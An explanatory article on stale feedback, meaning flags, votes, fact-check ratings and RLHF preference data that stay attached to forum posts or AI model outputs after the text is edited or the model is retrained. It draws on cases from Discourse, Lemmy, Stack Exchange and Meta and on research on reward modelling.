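# Stale feedback: judgements attached to outputs that have since changed

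## What stale feedback is

Stale feedback is a judgement of one version of a text, or of the output of one version of an AI model, that someone later treats as a judgement of another version. Forums, wikis, question-and-answer sites and chatbot companies all collect reports, votes, ratings and corrections. These judgements usually remain after authors edit their posts or developers retrain their models.

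A user of a forum running Discourse, an open-source discussion program, reported a post as inappropriate a minute after it went up because it contained a personal attack. Shortly afterwards the author removed the attack, so quickly that the software didn't mark the post as edited. In a thread on Discourse's support forum, *Do moderators see the latest version of a flagged post*, the user asked which text the moderators would see and whether it would be wiser to withdraw the report. The worry was reasonable, because a moderator who sees only the current text sees a harmless post with a complaint attached, and may well conclude that the complainant is touchy or has a grudge. Yet the complaint was accurate when the user made it, the author was right to delete the insult, and the moderator would be judging fairly by what was on the screen.

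### Queues, comparisons and addresses

The report went into a moderation queue, a list of items awaiting a moderator's decision. *In the Queue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators about how they use their queues. Users add posts and comments to the queue by reporting them. Reddit's spam filters add more, as does AutoModerator, a tool that checks posts against patterns a community has written. Moderators can approve an item in the queue, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the discussion under it.

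All but four of the respondents used the queue, and most of those treated it as a checklist to clear. One moderator usually cleared a queue of fewer than 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds an item for a queue near that limit. Most moderators regularly leave the queue to look up the surrounding conversation or the user's history, but they would have to suspect that a post had been edited before looking up its earlier wording. Reddit lists recently edited posts separately from reported ones. Microsoft gives the moderators of its question-and-answer site tabs for reported, escalated and deleted content, but none for edited content.

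Chatbot companies collect judgements for a different purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's opinions of its answers. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one; the prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. From a large stock of pairs the developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r, and whose scores should predict which answers people will choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

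P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives answer A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. In the last step, the developers train the original model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

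The feedback also starts to go stale at that last step, because people compared answers from the policy as it stood before training, and training changes the policy. Developers can keep using the pairs they have or pay for new ones as training proceeds, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls offline and online RLHF, respectively. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a working assumption in the field that the best pairs come from the model being trained or a close relative ("on-policy" data), and adds that the need for this is not well documented.

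In all these places, somebody stores a feedback record, which consists of a verdict (a report, vote, rating, comparison or correction, from a person or an automated judge) and some note of its target, who gave it and when. Very often the target is recorded only as an address, such as a post number, a link or the name of a model, and the content behind an address can change while the address stays the same. Jive Software's *Reviewing Content Moderation Requests*, a manual for a program that runs company forums, describes an example. An author who submits a post for approval can keep revising it while the request waits, and the moderator gets one item in the queue "no matter how many changes the author makes".

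A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. OpenAI offers developers a model called "chat-latest", and according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company put a newer model behind that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Ratings of "chat-latest" from July and December would carry the same label but apply to different models. Dating each rating helps only if someone also knows when the model changed. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked since when "gpt-4o" had stood for the dated model "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". One reply listed the dated model each name stood for, but not when the change had happened.

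RLHF comparisons are partly protected from this because the record normally contains the two answers themselves, so later edits can't change the text that was labelled. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list what researchers usually find in such data: the prompt, the candidate answers, the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. Their list does not include which model wrote the answers.

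### The definition and four tests

A version is one fixed state of a text or a model, and any change creates a new version. Feedback is stale when somebody uses a verdict on one version to judge another, and the same judge, applying the same standard, might decide differently about the second. The versions must differ, and the difference must put the verdict in doubt. Doubt is enough because people rarely ask the judge again. The judge and the standard must stay the same in this definition, to exclude verdicts that change for reasons unrelated to versions. For example, a stricter moderator can overturn a decision on an unedited post, and so can a forum that has since banned swearing.

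The insult case is a text mismatch, because the verdict is now attached to a different text from the one the judge read. In a model mismatch, the judged text is unchanged, but the model that produced it has changed, and someone treats the verdict as evidence about the current model. Both mismatches can affect a single thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer if the user later edits the answer and the company then updates the model.

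Whether feedback is stale depends on both the judgement and the change. Suppose forty readers upvote a forum answer on repairing a bicycle brake, and the author then adds a missing comma. The votes are still valid, since no voter would reconsider over a comma, but a comment pointing out the missing comma would now be stale. Adding or removing a comma can matter more when it changes the meaning. "Delete the backups, which are corrupt" means that all of them should be deleted. Without the comma, it more naturally means that only the corrupt ones should be.

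Inserting "not" is the stock example of a tiny edit with a large effect. ISFDB's *Help:Minor edit*, a guide for volunteers who maintain the Internet Speculative Fiction Database, says this one-word change does not count as minor because it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If the brake answer used to say that the repair is safe and now says that it is not safe, the forty upvotes now appear to endorse the opposite of what the voters endorsed. Some feedback remains valid even after this kind of edit, such as a complaint that the answer contains an advertising link.

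Now the author deletes the "not" again. The third version has exactly the same wording as the first, so the forty votes, which were stale while the "not" was there, are valid again. Votes from people who approved the second version are now stale. A rule that treats every vote older than the latest edit as stale would reject both groups, while comparing the current wording with the wording each person voted on would reject only the stale votes.

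Authors can also use rollback to evade moderation. When a post is reported for an insult, the author removes the insult, a moderator sees the clean post and dismisses the report, and the author puts the insult back. The report is then accurate again, but the moderator's dismissal is stale because it was based on the version without the insult.

When a model has been retrained but the judged answer hasn't changed, whether the feedback is stale depends on what it is used for. Say a user marks a chatbot's answer as wrong, and the company keeps the answer on file and retrains the model. The mark is still as good a verdict on the filed answer as it was before, but it may be worthless as evidence about the model that now runs under the same name, since the new model may get the question right. (The old model might also have got it right on a second try, because a policy only sets probabilities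 and two samples from it can differ.) A model mismatch makes feedback stale when training has changed the model's likely answers enough that the judge might judge them differently.

Such a verdict can be out of date in one respect and sound in another. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, describe how this comes about in translation at Amazon. Human editors correct the output of a translation system, the company later replaces the system, and the corrections on file concern the mistakes of a program no longer in service. Each correction still makes a true comparison, since the edited translation is better than the raw one. It may nonetheless be a poor thing to imitate if the new system already translates better than both. The researchers turn this into a definition. Let K be the set of quality dimensions, such as accuracy, fluency and style, and let Q_k be the quality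 of a translation on dimension k. Corrections are stale with respect to a new model if, in a non-negligible share of examples, there is a small subset S of K for which

Q_k(old correction) > Q_k(new model's output) for every k in S,
Q_k(old correction) < Q_k(new model's output) for every other k in K.

This definition is narrower than the general one because it requires the new model to be ahead on most dimensions. But it is measurable, and it allows that parts of S may still be useful.

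For translation from English to Hindi, Dhaipule and colleagues selected old corrections that modernised style or tidied punctuation and trained a newer model on them. They first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This changed the share of segments that passed all seven of their quality checks by −0.4 percentage points, less than the 1.3-point spread between runs of the test. A method they designed for stale corrections raised the share by 14.9 points, although the pass rate for accuracy alone fell by 5.4 points. For English to Turkish, where they used the old corrections without selecting among them, the gain was 4.6 points. Discarding feedback whenever the model changes would therefore waste some of it, at least where the new model still has weaknesses that the old corrections address.

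None of this depends on the size of the change. Contributors to MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, once discussed letting software decide whether an edit was minor by measuring the length of the difference between two versions. One of them recalled that overruling people's own labels in this way had upset users. A program that counts changed characters will also rank re-indenting a page far above inserting a "not", even though the "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. If editors label their own changes instead, the person deciding whether an edit made after a complaint is minor is often the one whose text drew the complaint. Software can also attach large consequences to trivial edits. In *Edited flagged posts leaves no paper trail of flagging*, DanQuayle reported that adding a full stop brought a hidden post back into view and removed its flag from the record.

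Changes to a model can also make feedback stale if they affect what was judged. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A rating from 23 September of how well GPT-6 Sol read a chart may therefore be stale, but the fix gives no reason to doubt a rating from the same day of how well it answered a plain-text question.

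### Neighbouring problems

Much feedback misleads for reasons unrelated to versions, and better version records would do little to fix it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has separate entries for two such problems, label noise, where annotators make mistakes or disagree, and preference ambiguity, where several answers are valid for users with different intentions. It also has an entry for distribution shift, which does involve a change of version, because the trained policy produces answers unlike those used to train the reward model.

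Some judgements are wrong from the start. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for annotators who had scored the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The researchers take the 47 as a sign of careless reading. Recovering the exact text that the judge saw helps distinguish such an error from stale feedback. The original text makes the 47 look worse, but it shows that the forum user who reported the insult was right. An edit can also hide an error. If someone reports a harmless post out of spite and the annoyed author then adds an insult, the report will look entirely justified to the moderator.

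Judges also change their minds about texts that haven't changed. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges in which the same PRISM annotator had rated both. In 136 pairs, about a fifth, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also examined 44 repeated exchanges selected for having differences that large. In the most extreme case, an annotator scored a one-line reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attribute most of the 44 cases to annotators who had no real opinion to report, and about a third to opinions formed on the spot. An annotator who gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model may have seen it once as balanced and once as evasive.

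*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information, includes a cleaner test. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same stored pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the participants were judging answers to their own questions, where taste matters a lot.

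Still, wavering on this scale makes staleness harder to measure. Suppose a forum shows an edited post to its original voters and a third of them change their votes. The edit may have had no effect. To find out, the forum would also have to show the old wording to a comparable group of voters, and count only the extra reversals among those who saw the edit. The definition has to allow for wavering too, since a judge "might decide differently" about any text on a second reading. A change therefore makes feedback stale only if it changes how likely each verdict is.

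Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that some of the change in people's judgements is in one direction. Raters who work for long periods under stressful conditions may come to prefer different answers, and if many of them share those conditions, averaging over raters will not remove the effect. This is a hypothesis they have not yet tested. If they are right, a batch of comparisons could drift from one month to the next while the answers and the model stay fixed, and the drift would look like a model mismatch to anyone who saw only the labels.

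The record alone often doesn't show which of these things happened. Habermolt is a platform where AI agents put forward opinions on behalf of their users. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that 8 of 91 users had ever revised those opinions, and that the platform cannot tell whether a revision corrects an agent's misrepresentation or records a real change of view. Flags on forum posts raise the same difficulty. Discourse by default gives users ten minutes to withdraw a flag. A user who does so may have misread the post, relented, or noticed that the author had fixed it, and only the fix involves a new version.

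Delay alone does not make a judgement stale. If a reader reports a two-year-old post that nobody has edited, the report still applies to the current text. The insult report became stale almost at once because the text it referred to had changed. Time matters because it gives other people the opportunity to change something. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, in which a supplier delivers weekly batches over about six weeks while the buyer tries to improve a model with them, and warns that data a team cannot fit into its training process often becomes stale. Those comparisons become stale because the team keeps training the model in the meantime. If the team left the model unchanged for the six weeks, the first batch would describe it as well as the last.

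Feedback can also go stale when the text stays the same but the facts it depends on change. An answer on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow may recommend a function that worked when readers voted for it but that the software's makers have since removed. Those readers might well vote differently today, but comparing versions of the answer would not reveal the problem, because its text has not changed. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) examines what people do after someone notices that an answer is obsolete, and distinguishes editing the old answer from posting a new one. A new answer starts with no votes, and the old votes stay with the text that readers voted on. If someone edits the old answer instead, the updated text keeps votes from people who never saw the new advice, which creates a text mismatch.

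## Reports on posts that are edited before or after review

The moderators in the insult case couldn't have found the reported wording in the post's history, even if they had suspected an edit. Discourse gives authors a grace period after posting, 300 seconds by default, during which an edit replaces the text without adding a version to the history. This keeps small typing corrections out of the history, but it also meant the insult wasn't recorded there. A developer explained in *Do moderators see the latest version of a flagged post* that the old wording survived only in the server's technical logs, "which are very hard to get to".

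The reason a reader gave for a flag, Discourse's term for a report, also affected what moderators saw. A flag marked "Inappropriate" led them to the current text. For a flag marked "Something Else", Discourse sent them a message with an excerpt of the post, and a participant who tested this found that the excerpt still showed the original wording after an edit. A reader reporting clear abuse had no way of knowing that choosing "Something Else" would preserve better evidence.

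The participants discussed several repairs. A forum could set its grace period to zero, but its histories would then fill up with corrections that authors made five seconds after posting. Discourse could store the grace-period edits and purge them after some days, which a developer accepted in principle but thought rather complex. In the end the developers took up a user's suggestion and made the grace period end as soon as somebody flags the post. (Their first attempt stopped authors from editing flagged posts at all, and they had to correct it.)

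The fix covers edits made after a flag, but not edits made between a reader opening the page and flagging the post. Suppose an author posts an insult at 12:00, a reader opens the page at 12:01, and the author removes the insult at 12:02. The reader, still seeing the old text, flags it at 12:03. Because the edit came before the flag and within the grace period, the history begins with the clean text, and the moderator still can't see the insult. To cover this case, the report would have to identify the version on the reader's screen.

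### An added full stop

DanQuayle's moderators had read the offending text and acted on it, but Discourse then erased the record, so they knew about the offence "only by the grace of our memory". When moderators agree with a flag, Discourse can hide the post, and the author can restore it by editing it after a wait, ten minutes by default. In the version DanQuayle was using, adding a full stop was enough. When a tester repeated the steps, the count of flags on the author's profile also went back to zero.

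The author then joined the thread to complain about the same bug. The author reported having edited the post substantially after the first flag, but when somebody flagged it again, the moderators couldn't see that it had already been changed. Without the edit history, the moderators had no evidence of the original offence, and the author couldn't prove having tried to correct it.

Later releases of Discourse kept the review record permanently, but a tester then noticed that the queue showed old decisions next to the post's current text. If a post had been edited since it was flagged, a moderator could appear to have upheld a complaint about a harmless post. The tester proposed showing the text as it stood when the flag came in.

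### Several reports, several versions

Discourse already stored the text of posts that its spam filter had caught or that were waiting for approval, as it was when they entered the queue. A developer considered doing the same for flagged posts but decided against it, because several people might flag different versions of a post and a single stored copy would not match all their complaints. The developer also thought moderators would want to see the latest version of whatever they were approving. Discourse therefore kept the current text in the queue and added a pencil icon that opens the post's edit history.

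If the software keeps only one copy of a reported post, a valid report can look wrong when the post is edited between reports. Suppose a post contains an insult, and Ann reports it. The author replaces the insult with an advertising link, which Ben reports as spam, and then deletes the link. A moderator who sees only the current text will think both reports are baseless. If the software saved a copy when Ann reported the post, her report looks right but Ben's still looks wrong. If it overwrote that copy when Ben reported the post, only his report looks right.

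This is a good argument against keeping one copy per post, but not against keeping one per report. Lemmy, an open-source program for running link-sharing forums, makes a copy for each report. In version 0.18.2, whenever somebody reports a post, Lemmy reads the post from the database and stores its title, link and body with the report. *PostReport*, Lemmy's current description of such a record, still lists all three. In Lemmy, Ann's report would contain the insult and Ben's would contain the advertising link. On the social network Mastodon, a reader instead attaches posts to a report by their ID numbers, according to Mastodon's *reports API methods*.

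Lemmy's server copies the text of a post when it receives a report, so if the author edits the post while the reader is still looking at the old page, the copy won't match what the reader saw. The server also stores the address of a link but not the linked page, which somebody else may change.

A complete edit history contains everything in Lemmy's copies, plus the intermediate versions. However, the moderator has to open the history and work out from the times which wording each reader reported, and the Reddit moderator who spends about four seconds on an item will not do that often. A history window can also be faulty. In *Revision history for flagged post isn't comparing the correct revisions*, a Discourse user described a flagged post whose history showed the new text on both sides of the comparison. A developer replied that this could not happen, but a tester reproduced the fault and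 found that the window compared the second version with itself whenever the author had edited a hidden post. Before the developers fixed this, the user had recovered the old wording from a moderators' message that happened to include an excerpt.

### Judging the text and judging the author

The developer who wanted moderators to see the latest version was right about one of the decisions they make. The case for showing them the reported version too can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

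1. To decide what readers should see from now on, a moderator needs the current version.
2. To decide what the author did, a moderator needs the version that the reader reported.
3. Moderators use the same queue to make both decisions.
4. The queue must therefore give them both versions.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because if an author has removed an insult from an otherwise helpful answer, hiding the answer deprives readers of the help without protecting them from anything. But "current" has to mean at the moment of decision, since an author can edit the post after the moderator reads it and before the moderator clicks "approve". A moderator who knows only the current text also has no reason to watch for the author putting the insult back.

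The second premise depends on what the forum's rules are about. A rule against insulting people concerns conduct, and the author had already broken it once other people could read the insult. The reported version also matters for judging the reader who complained, since rejecting an accurate report in effect tells the reader that it was mistaken. If the forum keeps its own copy of that version, it avoids at least one problem with asking readers for screenshots. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), which uses legal theory to analyse reporting systems, warns that people who control the evidence can mislead moderators by disclosing only part of it, for example by leaving out their own abusive messages.

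The company can't keep a copy of encrypted chats because it can't read the messages. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) explains that it also can't easily tell whether a reported message was really sent. Facebook introduced "message franking", a cryptographic method for checking a reported message without reading everybody's conversations. Later researchers extended the method to other kinds of chat, but it still covered only single messages, while moderators usually need to see the surrounding conversation. The 2025 paper therefore aims to make whole stretches of conversation verifiable.

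An edited message may have several versions to verify, and moderators and recipients may not have the same access to them. Messenger and WhatsApp, both owned by Meta, let senders edit a message for 15 minutes after sending it. Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) promises that people can report an edited message and that Meta will then see its previous versions. Meta's *Now You Can Edit Your WhatsApp Messages* (2023) explains that WhatsApp recipients see only a label saying that the message was edited, without the earlier wording.

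The third premise isn't true of a forum that never warns or suspends anybody, which could manage with the current version alone. Most forums judge both posts and authors, and their software can mistakenly treat a decision about a post as a decision about its author. In *Account left silenced without review when user deletes spam flagged post*, a manager of the Arduino electronics forum described how Discourse's automatic spam detector flags a suspicious post and silences the account that wrote it. A human is then supposed to check for mistakes. If the author deleted the post after being told about the flag, Discourse closed the review as "ignored", since there was no longer a post to review, and the account stayed silenced. An innocent newcomer who deleted the post to be cooperative could lose access to the forum without anyone reviewing the case. The developers have since fixed this.

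When a staff member deletes a Discourse post that has an unreviewed flag, the software also records that the staff member approved the flag, according to *Direct post deletion causes inappropriate automatic approval of "It's Illegal" flag*. The person who reported this behaviour thought it reasonable for ordinary flags, and it usually is. But if the staff member deleted the post because of something the author added after the flag, the record will show agreement with a complaint that nobody has considered.

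### A rejected edit on Codidact

After a decision, moderators and users may also need the version that was judged. On Codidact, a network of question-and-answer sites, users can suggest edits to each other's posts. A reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the site keeps a page that compares the original text with the proposed text.

In *Rejected suggested edit changes what is listed as the original text*, a user described a suggested edit that a reviewer had rejected about four hours earlier. The user had since added a formatting tag to the post. When the user returned to the rejected suggestion's page, the "original" text on the left included the new tag. The tag was 16 minutes old, so neither the person who suggested the edit nor the reviewer could have seen it.

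The decision was sound, because the reviewer had compared the right texts, but the software later showed the current post where the old one belonged. A reader who now sees the tag on the left and not on the right may wrongly think that the suggester wanted to delete it and that the reviewer rejected the suggestion for that reason. Codidact closed the report in April 2025 as a duplicate of an earlier one. These pages can stay up for years, and one *Review Suggested Edit* page on Codidact still displayed an approval from more than three years before.

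### Should authors get a clean slate?

Some people oppose keeping the reported version of a post. One participant in *Do moderators see the latest version of a flagged post* argued that when a user breaks a rule, sees the error and corrects the post, moderators don't need to see the "juvy" record, a reference to the juvenile records that courts seal. But the same participant thought moderators should see the record of a repeat offender who edits a post only because somebody has noticed it.

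The edited post looks the same in both cases, so a moderator who sees only that version has to treat both users alike. A moderator who sees the history can still be lenient, and has better grounds for it, because the history may show that the author removed the insult within a minute and before anybody complained. The objection does have some force, because a moderator who has just read a nasty insult may find it hard to be generous. A forum could deal with this by not punishing a first offence that the author promptly corrects, though it would need a record of offences to know which was the first.

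The evidence is mixed on whether people behave better after being corrected. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that Facebook users whose comments were deleted by the company's automated system later broke the rules less often. Their overall activity also fell but gradually recovered, while the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Hiding comments had only small and statistically insignificant effects. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports the result in its title, and recommends treating correcting content and changing authors' behaviour as related but separate aims. Neither finding is about authors who repaired their own posts, so the repentant user in the forum discussion is plausible, but nobody has measured how common such users are.

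### Removed text and privacy

Some authors have good reasons to keep others from seeing what they removed. In *Why can anyone view my deleted posts?*, a user of the Motley Fool's investment forum imagined posting something inappropriate by mistake and wrote, "I don't want anyone else to see it, even for only 24 hours." The user thought editing the words out would be safer than deleting the post, but tried it and found that the edit history was also visible.

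Such wishes are common. *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020) surveyed 191 people, and 82% said they had deleted posts from social media. The largest share of their deletions, 35%, came more than a week after posting. These figures show that people care about being able to remove old posts, but not how many would object if a few moderators kept a copy while dealing with a complaint, which is much less intrusive than a public history.

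The objection is strongest when the removed text harms somebody other than the author. If a post gives a private person's home address and five readers report it, a forum that stores a copy with every report has five more copies of the address, which remain after the author deletes the post. A related complaint on Discourse's support forum in September 2026 was that when authors delete posts that are waiting for review, the queue keeps the whole text and nobody can remove it.

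Privacy is therefore a reason to limit who can see the old version and for how long, and to let moderators black out an address once they have dealt with the report, but they should still have the evidence when they decide it. The argument for keeping both versions applies until the report is decided and the author can no longer appeal. After that, a forum may need only a note of what the author did, and the Discourse developer's idea of purging stored edits after a fixed number of days would work in most cases. X, formerly Twitter, gives deletion more weight. Deleting any version of an edited post there also deletes all the others, according to X's developer guide, *Edit Posts*.

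### Approvals, fact-checks and notes

Approvals also go stale. On a forum where moderators must approve posts before publication, a troll can submit something harmless, wait for approval and then edit in abuse. In November 2026, people were still replying to a request on Discourse's support forum to send edits of approved posts back to the review queue. Reviewing every edit would mean checking many minor corrections, but without any further review, an approval is worth little once the author edits the post.

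Meta has rules for a harder case, in which the original judgement was correct and the author then corrects the text. In many countries, independent fact-checkers rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, as updated in April 2025, explains that Meta adds a notice to posts rated false and may show them to fewer people. Accounts that repeatedly share such posts face further penalties. Meta has since ended the programme in the United States.

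An author who corrects such a post can ask for a review. A 2024 version of Instagram's help page allows one request per rating and recommends making it within seven days of the notification. The author must correct the false content and, for images and videos, state clearly in the caption that this is a correction. If the fact-checker accepts the correction, Meta removes the label, stops restricting the post and cancels the strike against the account. If several organisations have rated the post, all of them must change their ratings first. An author who deletes the post instead keeps the strike and can no longer get a review.

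A fact-checker can clear a corrected post only under certain conditions, and needs to know both the false version, to see what was wrong, and the current one, to see whether the author has fixed it. The public also has to be told about the error. Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* (2021) asks for a correction that makes the original error clear "even to someone just scrolling past". A silent edit would give people who remembered the old post no sign that it had been wrong.

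The arrangement's weakness is that it relies on the author to come forward. Someone who corrects a post but doesn't know about the review, or asks too late, may be left with a "false" label on a true statement. Copies make this worse, because Meta also applies ratings to posts that its software matches to one a fact-checker has rated. Lead Stories, another of the fact-checking organisations, tells publishers on its *Contact* page that it can lift only its own ratings, and that only Facebook can remove a label that Facebook has copied from one post to another.

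In the United States, Meta now relies on Community Notes, which are short notes that volunteers write on posts. Meta publishes a note if enough contributors who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* rules, updated in September 2026, include no procedure for a post whose author edits it after a note appears. Several of the rules would make a stale note hard to remove. Contributors can't edit a note after submitting it, although its writer can delete it. They can't change or withdraw their ratings, and the note's published status locks after two weeks. If a note seems unhelpful or irrelevant, the post's author may request an additional review by different contributors, which is probably the best option for someone who has corrected the post. But those contributors would need to know that the post had changed, or they might conclude that the note had been wrong from the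 start.

Meta is more careful when a note might apply to several posts. It asks contributors whether the note should also appear on identical or nearly identical posts, and copies it only if enough contributors agree. Asking them whether a note still applies after a substantial edit would deal with many stale notes.

X limits the problem by restricting edits. Users have 30 minutes to make up to five edits, and each edit creates a new post ID. Contributors submit a Community Note for a particular post ID, according to X's guide to its notes interface, so the company has enough information to identify which version a contributor wrote about. Readers can also open an edited post to see its earlier versions, according to X's *About Edit post*.

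### How often does it happen?

There appears to be no published measurement of how often people edit a post between a report and its review, or how often such an edit changes the decision. Discourse's developers thought the grace-period problem was "very rare", and one had never seen it. A moderator replied that it had recently happened on another forum and might seem rare because moderators had no history that would show it, adding, "I'm not confident I've caught all of them." This is a fair criticism of any estimate from that period, since the bug removed the evidence needed to count cases.

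Figures on editing suggest that reports have many chances to go stale. *SOTorrent* (2018), a dataset that reconstructs the history of Stack Overflow posts, shows that 13.9 million posts, or 36.1%, had been edited at least once. Posters made 87.4% of the edits to their own posts, and 78.2% of edits came on the day of posting, when a new post is also likely to be getting attention. But most of the edited posts were probably never reported, and many of the edits were probably trivial, so the share of reports that go stale could be far below 36%. It could also be higher than 36% if complaints prompt edits.

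Studies of fact-checking come closer, because they follow posts after a public judgement, but they count deletions rather than edits. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, examined 237,677 English-language posts on X for which contributors had written notes between October 2022 and June 2024. Users deleted 17.3% of the posts on which X displayed a note and 9.8% of those on which it didn't. The researchers estimate that displaying a note roughly doubled the odds of deletion (an increase of 103.4%). *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two further studies that also found more and faster deletions after notes.

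Authors on X had little chance to respond by editing, because half of the displayed notes appeared more than 18.1 hours after the post, long after X had closed it to edits. Some authors who deleted their posts, and some who left them up, might have corrected them if they could. The deletion figures therefore show that a public judgement leads a minority of authors to act, but they don't apply to forums or Instagram, where an author can rewrite the text and keep the post. The evidence on such rewriting is only anecdotal. StopFake's *Policy for Corrections* (2024) reports that some authors corrected their material after the Ukrainian fact-checkers had debunked it in 2023, but doesn't say how many.

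Unrecorded edits can distort research as well as moderation. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) treated articles from sources with a poor reputation as probable misinformation, and two reviewers read a sample to see how many were accurate. The paper notes that publishers sometimes update an article after someone has debunked it, usually once it has already spread. A reviewer who reads the corrected article will count it as accurate, so the original label looks more mistaken than it was. The paper put the error rate below 15%, but the true rate may have been lower because of these edits.

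Administrators of forums that keep the reported text could measure the problem fairly easily. On a Lemmy forum, for instance, they could compare the copy in each report with the post as it stood when a moderator decided the case, to find the share of reports whose text had changed. To find out how many of those changes mattered, they could show the old wording to some moderators and the new wording to others, and see how often their decisions differed.

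## Votes and comments spread over several versions

A forum can store a reader's report with the wording that reader saw, but a score combines many readers' votes, and if the author edits the post while votes are still coming in, those votes will be on different versions. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) describes a post's score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes, as the community's assessment of the post's usefulness and quality. After a substantial edit, part of that assessment applies to the earlier version.

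Suppose a question has two answers. Answer A contains an error, and 12 readers vote it up while 30 vote it down. The author then corrects the error, and the next 30 voters split 25 to 5 in its favour. Answer B gets 14 upvotes and 4 downvotes, and nobody ever edits it. If approval means upvotes as a share of all votes, the figures are:

| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
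| Answer A, original text | 12 | 30 | −18 | 29% |
| Answer A, corrected text | 25 | 5 | +20 | 83% |
| Answer A, all votes | 37 | 35 | +2 | 51% |
| Answer B | 14 | 4 | +10 | 78% |

The site displays +2 for A and +10 for B, so a reader who sorts by score sees B first. Yet A's current text has the higher approval, 83% against B's 78%. A's pooled 51% is an average of its two versions' approval rates, weighted by the number of votes each version received, and neither version's rate was close to 51%.

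With so few votes, the gap between 83% and 78% could easily be chance, so it is safest to conclude that the two answers are about equally good. The gap between A's two versions is much too large to put down to chance, but the displayed score doesn't show it. Showing percentages instead of scores wouldn't help. If A kept getting five upvotes for every downvote and B got no more votes, A would match B's score after 12 more votes, but would match B's pooled approval only after 342.

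A's old votes can also influence its new ones. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, studied two biases in voting on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Answers near the top of the page attract more votes, and voters tend to follow the majority. A corrected answer that starts from −18 is at a disadvantage on both counts. The researchers modelled the chance that a vote is positive as

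P(upvote) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)))

where q is the answer's quality, R the share of earlier votes that were positive, L the answer's relative length and D its position on the page. They fitted q and the weights λ, ν and β to past votes, then estimated how people would have voted if every answer had been at the top with an even split of earlier votes. In 79% of the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, the resulting ranking agreed better with the sentiment of readers' comments than the ranking by score did.

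This method treats the text of an answer as fixed. It gives extra weight to votes against the majority, so it would probably rate answer A more favourably than the raw score does, but it would still give two different texts a single quality estimate. The comments used to check the ranking have the same weakness, since complaints about A's old error would still count against it. *RAG-Reflect* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow keeps the time of every edit, so estimating a separate q for each substantially different text should be feasible.

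### Locked votes

Stack Exchange's voting rules take some account of edits. A voter can change or withdraw a vote for five minutes, after which the vote locks until somebody edits the post. Restoring an earlier version counts as an edit.

The lock is meant to prevent gaming. Without it, someone who had answered a question could vote down the competing answers, wait for their own to rise and collect upvotes, and then withdraw the downvotes. People could also take back old upvotes after a quarrel, and some users had been switching their votes back and forth to get an author's attention. The lock also causes problems for honest voters. One user upvoted code that checked whether a text contained only English characters, found in testing that it rejected spaces, and could no longer withdraw the vote. Another user replied that people should test an answer before voting for it.

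The exception for edited posts exists because an edit may remove whatever the voter was reacting to. The test is crude, since adding a comma unlocks votes just as a rewrite does. Users can even edit a post solely to unlock their own vote, which others on the site regard as close to abuse.

A bigger weakness is that unlocking a vote doesn't bring the voter back. Most people who vote on a programming answer came to solve a problem, and they have little reason to return once they have solved it or found a better answer. To update their votes, the 30 people who voted against answer A would have to return, notice the correction and read the answer again. Only five of them would need to switch to an upvote for A to overtake B, with a score of +12. A voter who likes the corrected text and never saw the original can't change those 30 votes.

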